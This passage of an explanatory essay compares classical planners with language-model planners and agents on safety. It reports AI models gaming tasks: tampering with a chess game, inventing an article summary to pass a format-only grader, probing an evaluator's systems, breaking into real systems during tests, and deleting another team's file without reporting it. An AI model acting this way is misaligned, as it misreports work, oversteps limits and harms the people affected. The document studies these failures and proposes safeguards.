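| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks depends on the mix of domains. It solved 44 of the 45 sandwich-making tasks, where Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but only 16 of the planetary rover tasks, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The three classical planners also have different strengths, and together they solve 253 tasks if the best one is picked for each domain. The best language model is therefore more fairly described as matching classical planners than beating them. Matching them is still remarkable because many of the tasks were hard. For example, GPT-5 wrote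 a valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps.

For several years, researchers had reported that language models could not plan reliably. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 older competition problems. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode, each solved 63%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two problems. Google and OpenAI have since moved on to Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2, so today's models can probably solve more problems than those tested.

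The language models all use orders of magnitude more energy than a classical planner to get these results. The classical planners typically needed seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on specialised chips. A company that already has a good domain file has little reason to pay for the extra hardware and energy. The models are more attractive when no such file exists, because they can also work from ordinary language and incomplete descriptions.

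Two missing guarantees matter more for safety. A language model cannot guarantee that its plan is the shortest. In the delivery problem with the stop switch, A* leaves the stop connected when the goal involves only package 1, because disconnecting it would add an unnecessary step. A language model might disconnect it anyway, and VAL would still approve the plan, because unnecessary steps don't make a plan invalid. Satisficing classical planners have the same weakness. A language model also cannot guarantee that no plan exists. A classical planner can establish this by searching every state, but a language model's report that a problem has no solution may be a mistake. In Goebel and Zips's tests, o1 sometimes concluded that a problem had no solution, although Fast Downward solved nearly all the problems.

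### Outside knowledge in a sealed task

In the scrambled tasks, where every name was a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out from the structure of the rules which puzzle it was solving, something a classical planner could never do. Its reasoning, which Google lets users read, shows it recognising Sokoban, for example, from the grid and the pushing. It consistently identified four of the eight domains (Sokoban, parcel transport, stacking blocks and painting floor tiles) and never identified the other four.

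Recognising a domain doesn't seem to explain the high scores. When names were scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in the domains it didn't. In parcel transport it solved four more tasks with scrambled names than with normal ones, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance.

The recognition matters for safety regardless of its effect on the score. A classical planner given scrambled delivery files has only the symbols to work with. A language model may identify the symbols as trucks and packages, and its training text also covered drivers, police and bribes, so the domain file no longer limits what the system can take into account.

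The domain file still limits which plans VAL will accept. If a model wrote a plan that included bribing a police officer, VAL would reject it at that step because the file contains no such action. As with the Mars routes that Claude planned, narrow outputs limit what a broadly informed model can do.

The same model can also work as an agent that runs commands on a computer and reads the results. The five candidate safeguards look very different in the two cases:

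| Possible safeguard | Model whose plans a validator checks | Model that runs commands on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed world model | Missing, but the validator applies one to each plan | Missing |
| Narrow domain and outputs | Present | Missing, unless the developer restricts the commands |
| Limited search | About as strong as the best classical planners | At least as strong, with feedback after each action |
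| No model of itself | Missing, but no listed action makes use of it | Missing |
| Human review | Possible before anyone acts | Often possible only afterwards |

Unlike Perseverance's On Board Planner, language models have read a great deal about AI systems and why people replace them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test based on this knowledge. A model acts as an email assistant and decides which messages its user should read. In one version, a colleague's message recommends switching to a better email assistant. In a control version, the message recommends a better assistant for Slack, the messaging program. The model does worse on the test if it hides the first message more often than the second. A delivery planner could fail such a test only if somebody had included the possibility of replacing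 planners in its domain file.

### A chess game with other ways to win

Chess allows an unusually clean comparison because engines and language models can do the same task with different outputs. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told several language models to win a game against a strong chess engine, which none of them was good enough to beat fairly. The models entered their moves by running commands on the same computer that held the game.

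Some of the models tampered with the game instead. OpenAI's o3 did so, or tried to, in 88% of its games, and an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, in 36%. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 never did. The opposing engine could not tamper with the game because it could only return a move.

o3 was told only to win, so one could argue that it took the order literally and did nothing wrong. When a later replication added a request not to cheat, o3 tampered or tried to tamper in 12% of games, down from 72%. Much of the behaviour therefore came from a loose instruction, which is the kind of problem that a better goal description can reduce. The remaining cases are harder to excuse because o3 had been asked not to cheat.

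Ngo's commenters disagreed about whether a powerful optimizer would be unsafe even at chess, and both sides look right in a way. A system that plays worse chess than Stockfish, but knows about computers and can use one, found a way to win that Stockfish could not represent. The trick affected only one program on one machine, so it is little evidence of whether such a system would seek power over people.

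### When there is no honest solution

The chess game was one of several tests in which the model could not succeed honestly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested leading models on eight kinds of task that reward an unintended shortcut. In one, a model has to complete a set of small jobs, but the file describing one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another task, a salesperson's valid sales fall short of a quota, and the model can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale. All the models took the shortcut at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models did so least often.

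The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the same problem in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, which a setup error had made impossible. The model kept looking for other ways to get the answer, and eventually tried to reach the institute's own testing systems from the open internet. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

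A classical planner handles an impossible problem much better than a language-model agent does, because it reports failure once it has exhausted the listed actions, while the agent nearly always has something else to try. Designers can copy part of the planner's behaviour by giving the model an explicit way to give up. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that this made gaming much less common but did not eliminate it. They found the same for instructions that ruled out a particular shortcut.

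Models cheat less often in everyday work than in these tests, since most everyday tasks have an honest solution. But people often give an agent a task without knowing whether it can be done.

### A simulation that was real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, but it found no sign of any goal beyond those tasks.

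The sentence about the simulation was meant to serve the same purpose as a closed world model. It would always be true for a classical planner, whose search changes only descriptions of the world. When an agent explores by running commands, whether a command is harmless practice or a real attack depends on how somebody has set up the network. A classical planner also has no views about its situation, so it can't reason its way to a convenient one.

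### Does better planning bring more cheating?

Language models offer some direct evidence about stronger search in a broad domain, which game engines could not. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested how this kind of training affects a model's honesty by comparing four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reasoning training. The second model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%.

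Part of that increase occurred because some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% elsewhere, perhaps because developers do much of this training on code, where a flawed automatic test can reward a shortcut. If so, the problem is more in the scoring than in the planning, as it was with Eurisko's H59.

They also varied how long a finished model could reason, which comes close to Yudkowsky's dial. All six models gamed their tasks more at the high setting than at the low one, but the effect was weak, and for three of them the margins of error overlapped. For every model, more reasoning reduced gaming on at least one kind of task. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. So the dial matters a little, but these results show no sign of a safe system becoming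 catastrophic as somebody turns it up. However, the tasks were deliberately easy to cheat at and would not reveal a scheme that only a very strong planner could find.

AISI found no clear link between models' ability and cheating across companies, and it attributes the differences to how developers train their models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

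### Can anyone read a learned plan?

Anyone can inspect a classical planner's search, for example by listing the states that A* examined for the delivery company, along with their scores. A neural network's calculations are millions of unlabeled numbers, called activations, so researchers have to run an experiment even to find out whether the network plans ahead.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. They removed its tree search and kept only the network that suggests moves. The network still plays well, with a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess, so perhaps it searches internally. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. They then trained a probe, a simple program that tries to predict something from a network's activations.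 The probe predicted the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

A network might contain such information without using it, so the researchers also changed the activations. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. When they replaced those for the square where the future move would land with values from a slightly different position, the network became much less likely to choose the right move now. If that move had a 50% chance of being chosen, the change would typically lower it to about 13%. Doing the same to the most influential unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%.

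In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how it does this varies a lot from position to position.

The Sokoban result is closer to classical planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the puzzle by trial and error in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in search procedure or world model. The researchers guessed that it might track, for each square, the direction from which it will next step there and the direction in which it will next push a box away. Probes could read both, and the predictions formed connected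 routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows.

The agent built these routes gradually, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels it started with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Its plan also improved while the researchers made it stand still for five steps.

In levels with a short route and a long one, they could also edit the plan by changing the activations to mark the short route as unused. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of the same size worked much less often. These results are strong evidence that the decoded routes guide the agent. But editing activations is a less dependable form of control than editing a classical planner's task file, which redirects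 the planner every time.

Both studies show that people can read some learned plans, but it helped that the researchers knew the rules of the game and could guess what a plan would look like. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves, because in the others they would not have known which moves to look for. They do not claim to know the algorithm Leela uses. Someone searching a language model for a plan to deceive a dispatcher would have no board, no list of legal moves and no known solution to check against.

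A system may also not follow a plan that an inspector has read correctly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela's look-ahead operates but learned preferences override it, so the network chooses a different move. An inspector who read only the look-ahead would predict the wrong move. A classical planner has no second process that could override its search.

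Language models write out some of their reasoning in words, which can make their plans much easier to read. Corrêa and colleagues could see in Gemini's text that it often solved block-stacking tasks by first putting every block on the table. Cheating is harder to find this way. AISI reports that models often did not mention it in their reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Asking the models afterwards did not help much either, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

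Leela and the Sokoban agent are hard to inspect but as harmless as Stockfish, since each can only make moves in its game. Language models lack that limit because they have broad abilities and people connect them to computers.

### Harms that nobody listed

Broad knowledge also has safety advantages. A classical planner can't avoid a harm that its model leaves out, such as driver exhaustion. A language model trained on text about tired drivers might suggest a second driver when planning the company's deliveries, even if the request doesn't mention hours.

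The designer of Russell's coffee robot would have to think of each penalty separately, but training a language model on human text and human judgements gives it something like a penalty for a vast number of harms at once. Nobody can look up the size of these penalties, and the chess results suggest that o3's penalty for cheating was small. The Claude models in the same test had the same opportunity and loose instruction, but they kept playing chess.

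More recent tests show how much models can differ. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Among other things, it measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the other end, with 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Such a wide range, even within one company, is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable planner will cheat when it can. Developers seem to have considerable control over how often their models cheat.

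The scenarios cover more than fooling a scoring program. In an example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This is almost the same failure as in Weld and Etzioni's overfull disk example.

A classical planner with a dont-disturb condition would never delete a protected file, provided that its model was right about which files the condition covers. Without the condition, it would delete any file whose removal made the plan shorter. GPT-6.2 Astra behaves well in more than 99% of runs without such a condition, but it fails in eight of every thousand. That is a lot for a system that may carry out thousands of tasks a day, and nobody can predict which runs will fail.

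## Can a learned model work with a classical planner and keep the planner's safeguards?

Language models sometimes misbehave unpredictably, and a classical planner can't run until someone writes its input files. Several research groups have combined the two. The language model writes the task file, the domain file, the heuristic or the plan, and a symbolic program does the searching or checking. The safety of such a system depends largely on which of these the language model writes.

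### One request, from English to a plan

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, had GPT-4 translate requests into PDDL and left the planning to Fast Downward. They tried this on a home robot with one gripper. A user asked it to move a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away an empty soup can on the side table. The request went through four stages:

| Stage | Who or what does it | What checks it |
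|---|---|---|
| Describe the robot's possible actions in a domain file | A human expert, once | Only the expert |
| Write a task file with the objects, distances, positions and goal | GPT-4, after seeing one example | The planner rejects bad syntax, but not false statements |
| Find the cheapest plan | Fast Downward | The search guarantees the result, given the two files |
| Put the plan into English or send it to the robot | GPT-4 or the robot's software | Nothing |

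In the resulting plan, the robot carries the bottle to the side table, puts it down, throws the can away, picks the bottle up again and goes on to the pantry. The plan has a total cost of 22 units, mostly distance. When GPT-4 planned the task by itself, its plan had the robot take the bottle to the pantry first and come back for the can, for a total cost of 31.

The guarantee covers only the third stage. If GPT-4 had swapped the two objects in the goal, Fast Downward would have found an optimal plan to throw away the mustard and store the empty can, and a plan validator would have accepted it. A validator checks the plan only against the two files, not against the user's request, so it can't detect a wrong goal or a wrong domain file.

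Liu and colleagues also tested 20 tasks in each of seven domains. Their method solved 90% of the block-stacking tasks, while GPT-4 alone wrote correct plans for at most 30%. Without an example task file to imitate, the method solved no tasks. Most of the other failures came from task files that left out a fact, such as which floor tiles are next to each other, and so made the problem unsolvable.

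That is a fairly safe way to fail, because under the closed-world assumption any action that needs the missing fact can't go ahead, so the robot does nothing. But leaving out a warning can allow actions that should be blocked. If a model failed to record that package 2 is on the police watch list, the planner would treat it as an ordinary package.

### How often do models get the goal wrong?

Balyo and colleagues measured translation errors in video game testing, where an expert writes one domain file for a game and testers then need hundreds of goals. They collected 90 goals from their company's staff, more than half of them from people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain file, and the correct response to those was to refuse and explain why.

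The six models scored between 92% and 96%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the best. All six date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The kind of error matters more than the exact score. The models wrote a goal for an inexpressible request in 18 of 270 cases, and wrongly refused an expressible one in nine of 270. One inexpressible request was to "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay". If a model drops the time limit, the goal is still valid, but the planner solves an easier problem than the tester asked about. The models made many more errors of this kind with an earlier version of the instructions, which did not give reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

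In a game, such an error makes a test misleading, but for the delivery company it could produce a plan that ignores a dispatcher's condition. A simple program could reduce this risk by turning the PDDL goal back into English with fixed templates, so that `(at package1 A)` always becomes "package 1 ends in A". The dispatcher could then notice a missing condition without relying on the language model a second time.

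### A model that proposes and a program that rejects

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes the plan itself. Critics examine each plan, and a controller combines their objections into a new prompt. The loop continues until every critic that checks correctness accepts a plan. People help write the domain model and clarify the request, but they don't take part in this loop because it would take too much of their time.

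GPT-4 alone wrote valid plans about 12% of the time on average. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL as the critic, it succeeded 82% of the time in block-stacking and 70% in logistics, but only about 10% in a version of block-stacking with disguised names. The paper's claim that language models can't plan is out of date, since the best ones now match classical planners on some benchmarks. An outside critic is still useful because even a strong model can write a bad plan.

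The language model can draw on knowledge from any source, but the system outputs only plans that the critics accept. This design is more flexible than a classical planner because a critic can be a simulator or a budget calculation, and nobody has to express the whole problem in PDDL. In a travel-planning test, critics for budgets and common sense raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate about sixfold, but the best earlier method had succeeded only 0.7% of the time.

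The flexibility can let bad plans through when the critics are imperfect. Some critics of style are language models, and Kambhampati and colleagues also had a model write some of the critics' code. Suppose a critic wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans, with independent errors. If the model proposes 15 bad plans in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is about 14%. VAL doesn't accept plans that are invalid under its domain model, however many it checks. The loop also can't prove that a problem has no solution, so a dispatcher who has forbidden the planner to disconnect the stop would learn only that 15 attempts had failed.

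### A model that writes the heuristic

Language models can also help a planner by writing its heuristic, without writing or editing the plan, the goal or the domain file. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write heuristics as short Python programs. For each of eight domains, a model wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training tasks. They put it into Pyperplan, a slow planner intended for teaching.

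Pyperplan solved 373 of 720 new tasks with heuristics from DeepSeek-R1 and 243 with FF's heuristic. Fast Downward, which is written in a much faster language, solved 324 with its best standard heuristic. The experiments cost about $7 in total. One of the winning heuristics, for stacking blocks, adds 1 for each block in the wrong place and 2 for every block on top of it.

This design keeps more of the classical safeguards than the other two. The search still applies the actions and tests the goal, so a bad heuristic can waste time but cannot produce an invalid plan. It can still affect which valid plan the planner returns. Corrêa and colleagues used a greedy search, and some of their elevator plans ran to 1,500 steps, while plans found with FF's heuristic never exceeded 800. In the delivery problem with the stop switch, a greedy planner that only has to move package 1 might disconnect the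 stop unnecessarily if the heuristic rates states with the stop disconnected as closer to the goal. A heuristic that wrongly rates a state as a dead end can also make the planner miss a solution.

The heuristic is also a program that runs inside the planner, so in principle it could read files or alter the search, as Eurisko's rules could. Running it in a sandbox that returns only a number is safer. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) points out that people can inspect and test such code, which they can't easily do with a neural network that guides a search directly.

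### A model that writes the rules

In all these designs, someone still has to supply reliable rules. Balyo and colleagues think language models can't yet replace experts in writing domain files, but researchers are trying to automate the work. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes both PDDL files from ordinary language. Its benchmark covers 23 domains and runs the resulting plans in a simulated environment. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses a planner to check whether generated files lead to executable plans. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) adds knowledge about meaning and repeated revision.

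Finding a plan is weak evidence that the rules are right. The faulty delivery file makes planning easier by leaving a truck in every city it has visited. *SPAR* (2025), which generates domain files for drones, uses a better test. It runs plans from the generated file in a trusted one, and vice versa. The faulty delivery file would fail the first test, because its six-step plan fails under the correct rules. It would pass the second, because the correct seven-step plans also work under the faulty rules. But both tests require a trusted domain file, and a company that has one doesn't need a language model to write another.

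Without a trusted domain file, people can supply other evidence. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) improves generated domain files with feedback from sample problems, plans and landmarks. A known landmark is a useful test because any file that lets a plan skip it must be wrong. Running plans in a realistic environment also helps, but it reveals only the harms that the environment represents. The *PDDLCoder* benchmark checks whether plans work and is not meant to show that the generated files mean the same as the originals.

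*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translations from ordinary language into formal notation usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so verification that relies on them can give false assurance. Checking each action as it happens is the most mature alternative, but its guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the agents completing the task safely.

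Automatic repair can remove a safeguard. When the rules forbid disconnecting the stop, the planner correctly reports that package 2 can't reach A. A repair loop that treats every unsolvable problem as a mistake in the files would send the files back to the language model, which could make the problem solvable by deleting the constraint or adding an action like relabelling the package. People should therefore keep the constraints and the goal where the model can't edit them, much as AlphaEvolve keeps its scoring program separate.

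When a language model writes the domain file, the planner's search is still sound and people can still list its outputs. The planner cannot use an action outside the file, and a reviewer can read the few definitions before a truck moves. If the model has added an action for bribing a police officer, the reviewer will see it. The closed world model still limits the planner, but it is a weaker safeguard because a system with broad knowledge and uncertain judgement chose its contents. A missing limit on driving hours is much harder to notice than an extra action.

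### Drexler's case for dividing the work

These systems are small examples of an arrangement that Drexler proposes for much more powerful AI. Section 26 of *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that superintelligent systems could safely provide design and planning services. Drexler uses engineering design as his example and concedes that an AI design system resembles the usual picture of a dangerous agent. But he argues that high-level design consists of distinct subtasks, none of which needs an agent, and that real projects divide the work further. He also sees human oversight as a source of value rather than an obstacle, and suggests adding models that predict what people would approve of.

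For the delivery company, separate services might write the domain file, search for plans and look for faults, and none of them would need a lasting goal of moving packages. This division would help, but less so if one language model filled every role. Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, but copies of one model can make the same mistake without colluding. If the service that looks for faults has the same blind spot as the one that wrote the domain file, it will accept the error.

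If a company rewards the service that explains plans to people based on results, the service may gain by manipulating the people who decide. In Section 25, Drexler proposes judging its advice by how well things would go if people followed it, so that it isn't rewarded for persuading them. He also warns that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

Bounded services may also not stay bounded once people connect them. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the whole system need more study. After GPT-4 appeared, he accepted that general agents might be easier to build than his report had assumed, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer. There is at least a commercial argument for a single agent. Someone who wants a system to earn money with little supervision may not want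 to assemble services and review their work, and a rival who skips the review can act sooner.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme, a more mathematical version of the same idea. ARIA (2025) described the original plan as combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs and building a "gatekeeper" AI that limits the risks from other AI agents.

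The design resembles a plan validator for a world with chance and continuous change. People and AI systems write a world model and a specification, which might cap the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. An AI then produces a controller and a proof certificate. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, this certificate is an efficiently checkable argument that the controller, combined with the world model, satisfies the specification. Only the checker has to be trustworthy, so a deceptive AI could write the proof without making the result less reliable.

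The programme has changed a lot since it began in 2024. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because leading models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from that research to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

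The critics mostly object to the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that we are far from having complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says some proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes verified software but says it cannot replace other work on AI safety.

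These objections are strong when a plan can affect people's bodies or a whole society. AI is rapidly making proofs easier to produce, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. But that theorem has a short, exact statement, unlike "do no harm with this drug." Ammann largely accepts the point, writing that as proof search grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully. The plan includes monitors that compare new observations with the world model, which could reveal some of the model's errors during use.

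The objections are weaker for software, because code already describes much of what a program will do. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Logistics is somewhere in between. One Safeguarded AI team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects of this kind will run to their scheduled end, but the agency has cancelled their next round of funding.
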